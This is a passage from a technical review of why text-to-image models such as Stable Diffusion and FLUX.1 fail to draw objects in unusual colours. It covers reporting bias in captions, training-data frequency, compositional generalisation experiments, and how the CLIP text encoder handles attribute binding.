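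In the failed images, a model that learned from these captions would still draw something blue, usually the plate, so the same picture would show both an override and leakage. The example doesn't explain a red tomato with no blue anywhere, which requires the model to give the word "blue" too little weight overall.

A model might neglect grammar because most captions can be understood without it. *DOS* (2025) analysed LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, and found that over 63% of the captions contain fewer than three noun phrases. When a caption names one object and one colour, a model can match them from the words alone. The figure is only weak support for this explanation, because it includes captions with two noun phrases, which can be ambiguous without grammar.

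There is also evidence that at least the first stage of generation, the text encoder, preserves the grammar. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match images with captions. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) found that a simple classifier could recover each object's attributes from CLIP's text embeddings more than 80% of the time, even for descriptions of many objects. But CLIP makes much less use of this information when it matches text to images. An image generator could likewise receive the grammar from the text encoder but make poor use of it.

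### When the captions are wrong or too few

Even a model that understood grammar perfectly would learn the wrong things from inaccurate captions. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) searched the captions of large training sets for thousands of concepts and used an image-tagging model to look for the same concepts in the pictures. They often found a concept in the caption but not the picture, or the other way round.

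In the invented example, suppose 10 of the 50 "blue tomato" captions belonged to pictures of red tomatoes, perhaps from a restaurant called the Blue Tomato. A perfect model of that data would draw a red tomato 20% of the time when prompted for a blue tomato. Ten mismatched captions would hardly matter for a common pairing with thousands of accurate ones.

Having few examples is also a problem, even if all of them are correct. A neural network uses the same weights for every caption, so what it learns from "a ripe tomato" and "a bowl of tomatoes" also affects what it draws for "a blue tomato". If the training data has only 50 blue tomatoes and perhaps a million red ones, the red ones are likely to have some influence.

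### What captions leave out

Counting captions can be a misleading way to measure a default because people tend to leave out what is obvious. This is called reporting bias. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) gives the example that "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana" in Google Books, although most people agree that bananas are typically yellow.

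They also asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours, and compared the answers with the colours mentioned in text. In Google Books, a colour word came directly before the object's name 5.6% of the time for objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and 20.3% of the time for objects that can be any colour, such as shirts.

Image captions have the same bias. *Is BERT Blind?* (2023) searched 2.33 billion English captions from LAION for colour words directly before the names of objects. The most frequent colour was green for bananas and black for cherries and swans. Guessing an object's usual colour from these counts was right for only 55% of the objects on one list and 71% on another. CLIP's text encoder got 80% and 82% right on the same lists. Since CLIP trains on pictures as well as text, it probably learned many of these colours from the pictures.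 An image model can do the same, so it can have a strong default that its captions seldom state.

People mention an object's colour more often when it is unusual for that object. *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions* (Westerbeek, Koolen and Maes, 2015) reports two experiments that measured this in Dutch speakers. Each speaker saw six different objects and described one so that a listener could pick it out. The colour was never necessary, because no other object in the picture was of the same kind. In the first experiment, which included red, green and blue tomatoes, speakers mentioned the colour more often the less typical it was ($r = -0.86$, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). In the second, they mentioned it for 75.3% of objects with an atypical colour and 14.3% of objects with a typical one.

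The table applies those two percentages to an invented set of 10,000 photographs of tomatoes.

| | All photographs | Caption names the colour | Caption omits the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red tomatoes | 9,900 | 1,416 | 8,484 |
| Blue tomatoes | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| Share that are blue | 1% | 5% | 0.3% |

Counting colour words would make blue tomatoes seem five times as common as they are. In captions that omit the colour, tomatoes are red even more consistently than tomatoes in general. A model learns from these captions what to draw when the prompt just says "a tomato", so reporting bias should make the default stronger. The rates are only a guide, because describing an object to a listener in a laboratory is different from captioning a photograph online.

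Stable Diffusion's training data shows this pattern for gender. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared training images for 62 occupations with images the model generated from prompts that didn't specify gender. Captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. Women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers overall, 40% of those whose captions stated a gender and 10% of those whose captions didn't. They also appeared in 10% of the model's images of engineers, the same share as in the training images whose captions didn't state a gender.

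Across all the occupations, Stable Diffusion 1.4 at first seemed to exaggerate the gender imbalance in its training data by an average of 12.6 percentage points. The difference fell to 4.4 points when Seshadri and colleagues compared its output only with training images whose captions omitted gender and resembled the prompts. Most of the apparent exaggeration therefore came from including images whose captions were unlike the prompts. This is good evidence about where defaults come from, but the researchers did not test whether the model could depart from them on request.

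Reporting bias may affect colour less than other things people leave out. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue that black looks much the same on a pair of shoes as on a horse, so a model can learn a colour from common examples and apply it to rare ones. They therefore left colour out of their study, which covered counting, negation, and spatial and temporal relations. Their argument is plausible, but it can't fully explain how image generators handle colour, because the nine models tested on GenColorBench were much worse at colouring fruit than clothes.

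Negation seems to be a harder case. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only about 0.1% of LAION captions describe something visibly absent from the picture, since people rarely mention what isn't in a photograph when they caption it. This scarcity may be one reason recent models so often fail when a prompt asks for a city park with no trees.

Using a language model to write the captions does not automatically solve this, since Kamath and colleagues also found reporting bias in training text written by GPT-4. Specific instructions helped more. When people captioned 100 photographs using the instructions from COCO, a standard captioning dataset, only 2 of the captions used negation, compared with 52 when the instructions asked for negation. Asking for every object's colour might similarly make colour captions more complete, but Kamath and colleagues did not test this.

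### Do rare pairings predict failure?

If defaults come from the training data, a model's failures should depend on what that data contains, and for single concepts they do. Udandarao and colleagues compared how often 4,029 concepts appeared in training data with how well 34 models, including 24 image generators, performed on them. Performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold increase in examples produced roughly the same gain. Their main result for the image generators used a score for how attractive the pictures were, but they report similar trends for how well the pictures matched the prompts.

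Single concepts can't explain the blue tomato, however, because "blue" and "tomato" are both common. The relevant question is whether they appear together less often than their separate frequencies would suggest. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures this. For two words $c_1$ and $c_2$,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(c_1, c_2) = \log \frac{p(c_1, c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

where $p(c_1, c_2)$ is the probability that a caption contains both words, and $p(c_1)$ and $p(c_2)$ are the probabilities that it contains each one. PMI is zero if the words appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, positive if they do so more often, and negative if less.

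Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a million captions include 2,000 with "tomato", 30,000 with "blue" and 40,000 with "red". By chance, "blue" and "tomato" would share 60 captions. If they share 15, the ratio is a quarter and the PMI is −1.4, using natural logarithms. "Red" and "tomato" would share 80 by chance, so if they share 800, the PMI is 2.3.

*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) tests whether the PMI of word pairs in LAION-400M predicts CLIP's accuracy. Qu and Xie chose 200,000 pairs, each combining an object category with another noun or adjective that is easy to picture. For each pair, a language model wrote a caption and an open version of FLUX.1 generated an image from the caption. They then tested whether CLIP could identify the object in the image.

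PMI and accuracy had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. CLIP was 14 percentage points more accurate on the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. That gap is a better measure of the effect's size than the correlation is. CLIP's answer for a single image is either right or wrong, so a correlation that high must come from averages over groups of images.

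This experiment tests recognition, mainly of objects that appear with other things, rather than generation. CLIP could fail to recognise a broom in an odd setting, but an image model might still be able to draw one there. Using FLUX.1 to draw the pictures is also somewhat circular, because if it drew the rare pairs badly, CLIP would look worse at recognising them than it is.

To reduce that problem, Qu and Xie pasted small pictures of other objects onto real photographs. The correlation was lower, at 0.75, but a gap of 10 points remained. The pasted objects were generated, but the main object was real, so poor drawing is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

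A more basic limitation of PMI for studying overrides is that it counts words without regard to grammar. A thousand captions about red tomatoes on blue plates give "blue" and "tomato" the same PMI as a thousand captions about blue tomatoes.

Another study from the same year seems to contradict Qu and Xie. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on combinations of objects that never occurred together in its training data, although each object occurred separately. CLIP found the right photograph for a caption about as well with these new combinations as with familiar ones.

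The geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies predicted success. For two objects, this is the square root of the product of their frequencies. If one object appears in a million training examples and the other in 100, the geometric mean is 10,000, far below the ordinary average of about 500,000. The rarer object therefore has a large effect on the prediction. Success can be predicted even for a combination that never appeared in the training data.

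The two results can both be true because the tasks are different. Wiedemer and colleagues used real photographs of plausible combinations, and CLIP could find the right one by looking for each object separately. Qu and Xie included much stranger combinations and asked CLIP to name one object even though the other was present. Neither task is much like drawing a blue tomato, where the model has to change the object itself. Wiedemer and colleagues expect their result to extend to an attribute of a single object, but they tested only combinations of objects.

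### An early test on generated images

Lovering and Pavlick (2023), in *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, tested generation directly, using relations instead of colours. Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw an astronaut riding a horse but had trouble with a horse riding an astronaut. They suspected that the common version interfered with the reversed one, as red tomatoes might interfere with blue ones.

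The researchers used a program to extract subjects, verbs and objects from about 1.4 billion captions in the model's training data. It found a complete relation in only about 10% of the captions. They then wrote 769 prompts for relations that occurred with different frequencies, generated one image for each prompt, and had five people rate how well the image matched the prompt. They converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and estimated the effect of each count while holding the others fixed.

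Frequency clearly helped. Among relations whose reverse never appeared in the data, each tenfold increase in examples raised the score by 0.31. But the model drew some relations well that had appeared at most 10 times, and it failed on some common ones. In a sample of those failures on common relations, it usually drew the right things but often got the action between them wrong.

The evidence that a common relation interferes with its reverse was much weaker. The table shows the estimated effect of a tenfold increase in the reversed relation.

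| Requested relation | Effect on the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| More common than its reverse | −0.40 | below 0.01 |
| Less common than its reverse | −0.11 | 0.11 |
| Absent from the training data | −0.06 | 0.38 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if there were no real effect. Only the last two rows resemble an override, because there the prompt goes against the more common version. Neither effect is statistically significant. Lovering and Pavlick had expected the interference to be strongest in these cases, and they acknowledge that they did not find strong evidence for their original explanation of the horse and the astronaut.

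They suggest that low scores on the less common relations may have hidden the effect. That is possible, but those relations averaged 0.46, compared with 0.50 for the more common ones, so their scores could still have fallen considerably.

For relations absent from the data, the role a word usually plays was a better predictor of image quality. The more often the prompt's subject appeared as the object of other actions, the worse the image. On this account, "a ball chasing a dog" fails mainly because balls are usually the object of an action, and less because of how often dogs chase balls in the data. By analogy, the word "tomato" would carry a default colour that the model applies to any prompt containing the word. Lovering and Pavlick did not test adjectives, so the colour analogy is a guess.

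### Why the correlations don't settle the cause

A correlation between frequency and success can't prove that too few examples cause the failures, because the reason a pairing is rare may also make it hard to draw. Captions seldom describe a ball chasing a dog because balls don't chase anything, and it isn't obvious what such a picture should look like. Lovering and Pavlick kept only relations that someone could in principle draw, but they note that whatever makes a relation common may also affect the result.

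The way researchers score the images can also create a correlation. Qu and Xie found that LLaVA, a VLM that uses CLIP to process images, was more likely to answer "yes" correctly when the concepts in the question often occurred together. A judge with this bias would reject some correct pictures of rare pairs, which could account for part of the drop that Lei and colleagues measured on such pairs with a VLM judge.

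None of these studies counted how often an object appears in an unusual colour in the training images and then measured how often a model gets that colour wrong when a prompt asks for it. Even a study that did both would leave the cause uncertain, because blue tomatoes differ from red ones in more than how often they appear. A stronger test would be to change how often a pairing appears in the training data, retrain the model and see whether its images change.

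## Can a model draw a pairing it never saw in training?

Small diffusion models can often draw a pairing that was missing from their training data, such as a blue triangle when every triangle in that data was red. They are more likely to fail when the data contains few different pairings or when the captions leave out the colour.

Researchers test this by training a model on some pairs of object and attribute, then asking it to draw pairs they held out. This can show that missing data causes failures, which counting web captions can't, because a pairing that is rare on the web may also be hard to draw for other reasons. A blue triangle is no harder to draw than a red one, so if a model fails on blue triangles only when its training data lacks them, the missing data caused the failure. The researchers also know that the training data contained no blue triangles, which is almost impossible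 to check across billions of web images.

### Birds and flowers in new colours

Park, Azadi and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of this kind in *Benchmark for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis*, before diffusion models became the dominant image generators. They used captioned photographs of 200 bird species and 102 kinds of flower. They randomly picked 10% of the adjective–noun pairs in the captions, choosing only from pairs of middling frequency, and excluded every image described with one of those pairs from training. The colour test held out 29 pairs for birds and 18 for flowers, and a separate test held out shape pairs such as "long beak". This split applies to the models' original training data, unlike T2I-CompBench's seen and unseen prompts.

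The new pairs appeared in two sets of test captions. The "unseen" captions were real descriptions of the held-out photographs. The "swapped" captions were ordinary ones with an adjective changed, so that a bird's curvy red beak became a curvy blue one. An unseen caption might be hard just because it is long or complicated, but a swapped caption is as simple as the original.

The team trained three generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of model in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. For each image from the best GAN, five crowdworkers chose whether the original or the swapped caption fitted better. The table gives the percentage of images that a majority matched to the caption used to generate them. Each percentage is based on 100 images.

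| Test | Original caption | Swapped caption |
|---|---|---|
| Bird colours | 88 | 65 |
| Flower colours | 93 | 41 |
| Bird shapes | 68 | 45 |
| Flower shapes | 71 | 39 |

Workers could also answer "about the same", so the 41% doesn't mean that most of the other flowers kept their original colour. Some probably did, but the study doesn't count how many. It also shows some leakage, such as a "blue eye" that turned the bird's bill and head blue.

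On an automatic test based on picking the right caption out of 100, the best model's scores for bird colours were 54% on original captions, 51% on unseen ones and 42% on swapped ones. The team suggests that the rest of a real caption often reveals the species, which helps the model even when one pair is new. In a swapped caption, the same clues point to a bird of a different colour. A blue tomato poses a similar problem, because the word "tomato" itself suggests red.

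However, these results come from giving different prompts to the same model. A blue beak on an otherwise ordinary bird might have been difficult to draw even if the training data had included blue beaks. To test whether the missing pairing causes the failure, researchers need to change the training data and keep the prompt the same, which is much easier with simple shapes.

### Learning to draw a blue triangle

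In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small diffusion models on 5,000 pictures of single shapes. Each shape was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The models received a code for these three features instead of text, so a text encoder could not cause any failures. The training data covered only four of the eight combinations: large red circles, small red circles, large blue circles and large red triangles, so every triangle was red.

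The model eventually drew all four missing combinations. After 10 passes through the data, it still strongly favoured red, the majority colour. After about 20, it could draw combinations that differed from the training examples by one feature, such as a large blue triangle. The small blue triangle, which differed by two, took about 40 passes. So for a while the model drew a red triangle when asked for a blue one, much like an override, but further training fixed this.

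The last combination appeared suddenly because a picture counts as correct only when all its features are correct. If the model gets each of three features right half the time, and the errors are independent, only 12.5% of pictures are fully correct. At 90% per feature, 73% are. Okawa and colleagues describe this with a simple formula. If a model has a probability $p$ of learning each of $n$ skills at every step, the probability that it has learned all of them after $t$ steps is

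$$P = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

With $p = 0.05$, a model has a 64% chance of having learned any given skill after 20 steps, but only a 26% chance of having learned all three. The formula assumes that the model learns the skills independently, which is doubtful for an object whose colour helps to identify it.

In tests that varied the number of large blue circles in the training data, the model began to learn to change colour with about 10. Changing shape required more examples.

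A second training set with different combinations caused a lasting failure. Its only small shapes were blue triangles, and the model drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Fine-tuning on an extra combination either left the error in place or made the model lose what it had learned before. In the first training set, each feature changed at least once while the other two stayed the same. In the second, size never changed on its own, so nothing in the training data distinguished "small" from "small triangle".

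### How many different pairings are enough?

Two shapes and two colours make only four pairs, so few can be left out of training. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used four or eight shapes and eight or 16 colours. The researchers trained models on 12 different selections of pairs, each with about 15,000 images, so a selection with more pairs had fewer images of each pair. A generated image counted as correct if both the shape and the colour were right.

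| Average number of colours seen per shape | Selections tested | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 38–42% |
| 4 | 4 | 59–100% |
| 6 or more | 6 | 100% |

Variety mattered more than the number of images. In a related experiment, more images of the same pairs gave no consistent improvement. By analogy, another million photographs of red tomatoes would do little to help a model draw blue ones, whereas photographs of tomatoes in several other colours might help. When variety was low, results also depended heavily on chance. With four shapes seen in two colours each, the results of three training runs on the same data had a standard deviation of 38 percentage points.

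These averages don't cover the case where most objects come in many colours but one object comes in a single colour. *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested something similar with positions instead of colours. The study trained models on pictures of one icon above another, using sets of 30 to 90 icons, and tested them on pairs that were not in the training data.

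When every icon appeared in both positions equally often, the models drew all the new pairs correctly. When some icons appeared only at the top or only at the bottom, accuracy never reached 100% and stayed below 50% for the smaller icon sets. The percentage of all possible pairs that appeared in the training data predicted success poorly.

Chang and colleagues measured balance with entropy. For an icon that appears at the top in a share $q$ of its pictures, the score is

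$$H = -\frac{q\log q + (1-q)\log(1-q)}{\log 2}$$

This gives 1 for an even split, 0.47 for a split of nine to one, and 0 for an icon that never changes position. Uneven splits lowered accuracy less when there were many icons than when there were few. Adding icons helped much less if some of them were always in the same position. If colours behave like positions, a few images of blue tomatoes in the training data would be far better than none.

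The results on photographs were less clear-cut. Chang and colleagues used pictures of two household objects side by side, with 15 kinds of object in total. A model trained on a balanced selection of these pictures drew 49% of the new arrangements correctly, compared with 10% to 29% for models trained on skewed selections of roughly the same size. But the lowest score came from a selection in which every object appeared on both sides, though unevenly, so a few examples of an object on its less common side were not enough in this experiment.

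A moderately uneven distribution of colours in the training data seems to do little harm. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained models on rendered scenes with one sphere and one cube, each in one of ten colours. The models drew the requested colours more than 90% of the time, even when the most common sphere colour was 7.5 times as frequent as the rarest. Gaudi and colleagues similarly got a near-perfect result with unevenly coloured digits. But the colours of real tomatoes are far more uneven than that.

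Jeong and colleagues also held out 10 to 80 of the 100 possible colour pairs from training. Accuracy on the missing pairs fell as they held out more, although larger datasets helped. When the model got a colour wrong, it usually drew a similar one, such as red or blue instead of purple. This tests attribute binding more than overrides, because both objects still appeared in all ten colours and only certain combinations, such as a red sphere next to a green cube, were missing.

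A model's ability to combine what it has learned depends partly on how it makes its predictions, not only on the variety of its training data. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, examined models that had to draw more objects than they had seen together in training. The models that succeeded made local predictions, meaning that each part of the image depended on only a few pixels and a few parts of the prompt. The models that failed did not, but one of them succeeded when it was forced to predict locally. This might not help a model draw a blue tomato, because "blue" and "tomato" have to control the same pixels, whereas separate objects occupy different parts of the image.

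### Captions that leave out the colour

The experiments so far always gave the model the colour of each object it trained on. Real captions often omit the colour, especially when it is the usual one for that object. Park, Okawa and colleagues reproduced this omission with shapes in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024). They trained a model on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, using labels for colour and shape instead of captions, and then asked it for a blue triangle.

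When all the training labels were complete, the model drew a blue triangle when asked for one. The researchers then deleted "red" from a growing share of the labels on red triangles, without changing the pictures. As more labels lost the word, the model drew the requested blue triangles in purple, and when all the red triangles' labels had lost it, the model drew them in red.

This is the clearest evidence that reporting bias can cause overrides. When asked for a blue triangle, which it had never seen, the model drew a red one if "red" had been left out of the training labels, but not if it had been included. Without "red" in the labels, the model probably learns to associate "triangle" with the colour as well as the shape. Park and colleagues compare this to strawberries, and show that a leading model of the time drew a red one when the prompt asked for yellow.

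The override was complete only when no triangle had a colour label. When only some of the labels were missing, the model produced a compromise colour. Web captions sometimes mention red tomatoes, and occasionally tomatoes of other colours, so the experiment doesn't show how incomplete real captions must be before they cause a full override.

### A missing ability or one that prompts don't reach

A model that draws a red triangle when asked for a blue one may be unable to draw blue triangles, or it may be able to but fail to do so when given an ordinary prompt. To distinguish between these possibilities, Park and colleagues saved a model at many points during training and tried several ways to get the same picture from it.

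This model's training data contained large red, large blue and small red circles, but no small blue ones. Besides the ordinary prompt, the researchers tried "overprompting", which exaggerates the colour code, for example from a slightly bluish grey to a stronger blue. They also tried steering, which adds the direction for a concept such as blue to the model's internal vectors, or subtracts it from them. Neither method changes the model's weights.

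Both methods worked consistently in all five training runs from about 6,000 training steps onwards. Ordinary prompts took about 8,000 steps in some runs and never worked in others. None of the methods worked before the ability formed, and classifier-free guidance also became effective only after that. When the researchers put the prompt-processing part of a fully trained model into an earlier version, ordinary prompts began to work at about the same point in training as steering. This suggests that the later training mostly connected the prompt to an ability the model already had.

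A model trained on incomplete labels can also be able to draw a pairing that ordinary prompts fail to produce. With "red" missing from half the labels on red triangles, ordinary prompts for blue triangles still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps, while overprompting reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000. Park and colleagues report this result only for the half-labelled data, so overprompting may not work when the labels never mention the colour.

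Without changing the weights, better wording, different starting noise, stronger guidance or a change to the internal vectors could bring out an ability that the model has but doesn't use. If the ability is missing, these methods should mostly fail, and the model needs more training. Latent optimisation is harder to predict, because an outside loss that rewards blue pixels might tint a tomato blue even if the model could not have drawn a blue tomato by itself.

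Guidance didn't remove the limit on circle size in an experiment by Sethi and colleagues. They trained a model on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels and asked it for larger ones. Without extra guidance, it could draw circles with radii of up to 22 pixels. Moderate guidance raised the limit to 24, but strong guidance made the results worse.

When large models get colours wrong, it looks more like a failure to use an ability than a lack of it. FLUX.1 drew the white stop sign, black ladybug and blue pomegranate correctly about one time in six, which would be hard to explain if it couldn't draw any of them. This result doesn't show which remedy will raise the success rate, or whether the same is true of stranger requests.

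### From simple shapes to large models

Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large models, and compare their experiments to studying mice to form ideas about the human brain. Jeong and colleagues criticise earlier studies of single objects for often giving colour as a continuous value, such as an amount of red, green and blue. The model therefore saw many intermediate shades, which makes a missing combination easier to fill in than if each colour were a separate word.

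Tests on photographs of faces show that composition gets harder with realistic images. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) tested a combination of three facial attributes that was missing from training. For each generated face, the researchers found the most similar real photograph in a set covering eight combinations of attributes. That photograph had the requested combination for only 27% of the images from a diffusion model and 21% of those from MaskGIT, a model that fills in discrete image tokens. With 100 images per model, the difference between the two could be due to chance, but both did much worse than the best models trained on shapes.

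Park and colleagues also found signs of unused abilities in a model trained on faces. They left women with hats out of the training images, and after two million training steps the model still could not draw them from ordinary prompts, but it did draw them with steering. This makes it less likely that the effect is specific to coloured circles, although the model was still small and the images were all faces.

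Examples from a large model also fit the idea that variety in the training data matters. In Okawa and colleagues' examples, Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew lizards and goldfish in unusual colours, but when asked for a coloured panda, it changed the background or the lighting instead. They suggest that the model had seen pandas in too few colours. This is plausible, but they did not check the training data, and a few hand-picked examples can't rule out other explanations.

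Most of the small models also had an advantage over large ones because they received a clean code for each feature instead of a sentence. When Sethi and colleagues replaced a circle's numerical size with CLIP's embedding of a sentence that stated it, the model still drew every size it had trained on, but its accuracy on the sizes in between fell from 97% to 13%. This was a single run that tested size, not colour, so it is only weak evidence about tomatoes. It does suggest that a model that combines features well can still fail because of the form in which it receives the prompt.

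## Does the text encoder lose the unusual attribute?

The text encoder usually keeps the unusual attribute, so the vectors it produces for "a blue tomato" still contain the colour in some form. In models that use CLIP, though, the colour is only loosely connected to the object, and the connection may be even looser when the colour is unusual. Newer encoders seem to leave the colour mostly in the vector for "blue", so the image generator has to combine it with the tomato.

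The generator receives the encoder's output, not the words, so if the encoder lost the colour, a remedy that changed only the generator could not recover it.

### Why CLIP can manage without grammar

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which reduces its input to a single vector. Training takes a batch of images with their captions and computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ between image $i$ and caption $j$. For each image, it then lowers the standard contrastive loss

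$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ controls how heavily close rivals count. A second loss does the same for each caption against all the images. Both fall when an image is more similar to its own caption than to the others in the batch.

Most of those other captions describe unrelated things. CLIP can choose "a red tomato on a blue plate" over "two dogs on a beach" just by recognizing a tomato and a plate. It would need grammar to rule out "a blue tomato on a red plate", but the batch almost never contains such a caption. CLIP can therefore do well in training by treating a caption as a "bag of concepts", an unordered collection of the things and qualities it mentions.

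The loss also directly trains only one of the vectors that Stable Diffusion uses. In CLIP's text encoder, the vector for each token can include information only from that token and the ones before it. CLIP represents the whole caption by the vector of the end token, a marker placed after the last word. Zhuang and colleagues point out that the vectors for the individual words get no direct training. Stable Diffusion still uses them, along with the vectors for the end token and the padding.

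### The purple lemon

In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) showed how badly CLIP can match colours to objects. They made 494 pictures, each showing two different kinds of fruit or vegetable side by side, from photographs of 13 kinds on white backgrounds. For each picture, they tested five sentences about one of the objects, such as "In this picture, the color of the lemon is purple", each with a different colour. They counted the sentence that CLIP rated most similar to the picture as its answer.

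Given a picture of a lemon and an eggplant, CLIP labelled the lemon purple and the eggplant yellow. To find out whether this depended on the usual colours, the team used Stable Diffusion 2.0 to make a second set of pictures of fruit and vegetables in unnatural colours, and removed the bad ones by hand. The table gives the percentage of answers for each colour.

| Picture | Colour of the object in question | Colour of the other object |
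|---|---|---|
| One object, usual colour | 93 | – |
| Two objects, usual colours | 1 | 93 |
| One object, unusual colour | 80 | – |
| Two objects, unusual colours | 44 | 52 |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often CLIP named the other object's colour, with 93% in its main table and 80% in a chart caption. Either way, CLIP did far worse than random guessing, which would be right 20% of the time.

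Yamada and colleagues explain this by suggesting that CLIP treats the picture and the caption as bags of concepts. The word "lemon" already covers the lemon and its yellow colour, so "yellow lemon" leaves out the eggplant. "Purple lemon" covers more of the picture because purple is associated with eggplants. When the lemon is red and the eggplant is green, neither object's name implies its colour, and CLIP picks between the two colours almost at random.

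CLIP can therefore recognise an odd colour, since it was correct on 80% of the single objects in unnatural colours. But it doesn't link the colour to the object when the picture contains a second one. The drop from 93% to 80% may mean that odd colours are a little harder to recognise, or only that the generated pictures were less clear than the photographs.

Not every model had this problem. OFA, which was trained only to predict text one token at a time, named the right colour for 86% of the two-object photographs and the other object's colour for 8%. Models trained with a contrastive loss did much worse, but they differ from OFA in other ways, so the loss may not be the only reason.

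Yamada and colleagues tried to fix CLIP by adding a transformer layer that processes the image and text together and training it on questions about pictures. On the photographs, the new model named the other object's colour only 9% of the time. But on pairs in unnatural colours, its accuracy fell from 44% to 22%, and about 70% of its answers named a colour that neither object had. They suspect that the extra training mostly taught it which colours objects usually have. If so, the fix reduced one error by strengthening the model's bias toward usual colours, and a remedy for binding in an image generator could do the same.

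### Is the colour missing or just hard to match?

The lemon test uses both of CLIP's encoders, but Stable Diffusion uses only the text encoder. The fault could therefore lie in comparing the image and text vectors, which might not affect image generation.

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* separates these possibilities. When CLIP had to choose between a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped, it was right 50% to 58% of the time, which is close to chance. Simple classifiers that predicted each object's attribute from the text vector alone were right 99% to 100% of the time on descriptions of two shapes or two animals, even though the tested pairings were absent from their training data.

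Those classifiers would have scored well even if the text vectors held little information about which attribute belonged to which object. As a check, the team trained encoders to recognise which attributes were present without linking them to objects, and classifiers using those encoders' text vectors still scored 85%. CLIP's score should therefore be compared with 85%, not the 12% expected from guessing.

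In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers left CLIP unchanged but multiplied its text vectors by a single matrix trained to tell correct captions from swapped ones. Accuracy rose to 94–97%. The text vectors must have contained most of the information about which object had which attribute, in a form that CLIP's own comparison with images didn't use.

An image generator could probably learn a similar correction, because cross-attention multiplies every text vector by learned matrices. However, most captions provide little training signal for it.

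### Where Stable Diffusion finds the colour

To study unusual colours, Zhuang and colleagues combined 60 familiar objects with seven colours and measured how much each colour word changed the vectors for the object and the end token. For "chair", the seven colours had fairly similar effects. For "sheep" there was a large gap between black and white, and "blue apple" stood apart from apples in other colours. The end token's vector varied less than the objects' vectors.

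This uneven pattern, which they call attribute bias, shows that the encoder treats some pairings differently, but not that it loses the unusual colour. A colour word that changes the object's vector a lot might even be represented more strongly in it than one that hardly changes the vector.

Their embedding-swap experiment is better evidence because it tests how changing the vectors affects the images. They encoded a prompt with the colour ("blue apple") and without it ("apple"), then replaced some of the first prompt's vectors with those from the second, always keeping the vector for the colour word. The table summarises what Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew for unusual pairings.

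| Vectors encoded with the colour | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Object, end token and padding (the normal prompt) | requested colour, but less realistic |
| End token and padding only | requested colour, but less realistic |
| Object only | realistic, with the colour often missing |
| None of these | realistic, without the colour |

The vector for "blue" was present in every case, but it was not enough to make the apple blue. Most of the colour's effect seems to have come through the end token and padding. The object's vector also had some effect, since when the prompt asked for a red cat, the cat showed some red in the third case but none in the fourth.

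The experiment also suggests why overrides happen. When the end token and padding no longer carried the unusual colour, the model went back to a realistic picture of the ordinary object. Zhuang and colleagues think something like this happens in normal prompts, because the padding vectors become less like the end token's vector the further they are from it, and the similarity falls faster for "blue apple" than for "red chair". In another test, they kept the colour in only one third of the end and padding vectors at a time. The colour was clear in the image when they kept it in the first third, but faint or missing when they kept it in a later third.

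They illustrate all this with a handful of images and don't report how often each result occurred. For a blue banana, all four versions were badly deformed.

### Does the padding matter, or only the end token?

The swaps don't show whether the padding carries the colour, because Zhuang and colleagues always replaced the end token too. Even the first third of the vectors in their last test included the end token.

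*Padding Tone* (2025) tested the padding separately in six models. It used 500 prompts with ten seeds each, and replaced the padding vectors with ones from a prompt that contained only padding. In Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, the images matched their prompts as well as before. The padding carried meaning in two models whose developers had trained the text encoder for image generation instead of leaving it frozen.

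By contrast, the end token alone worked nearly as well as the full prompt in the two models that rely only on CLIP. Stable Diffusion 2 scored 0.31 on image-prompt match with just the end token and 0.33 with the full prompt, and SDXL scored 0.30 and 0.34. The end token therefore probably produced much of the effect that Zhuang and colleagues attribute to the padding.

But *Padding Tone* did not test Stable Diffusion 1.4, and its score is based on CLIP. Zhuang and colleagues found that this score can be about the same whether or not an image shows the unusual colour. If the padding helped make a few apples blue, the effect might not be visible in the average over 500 varied prompts.

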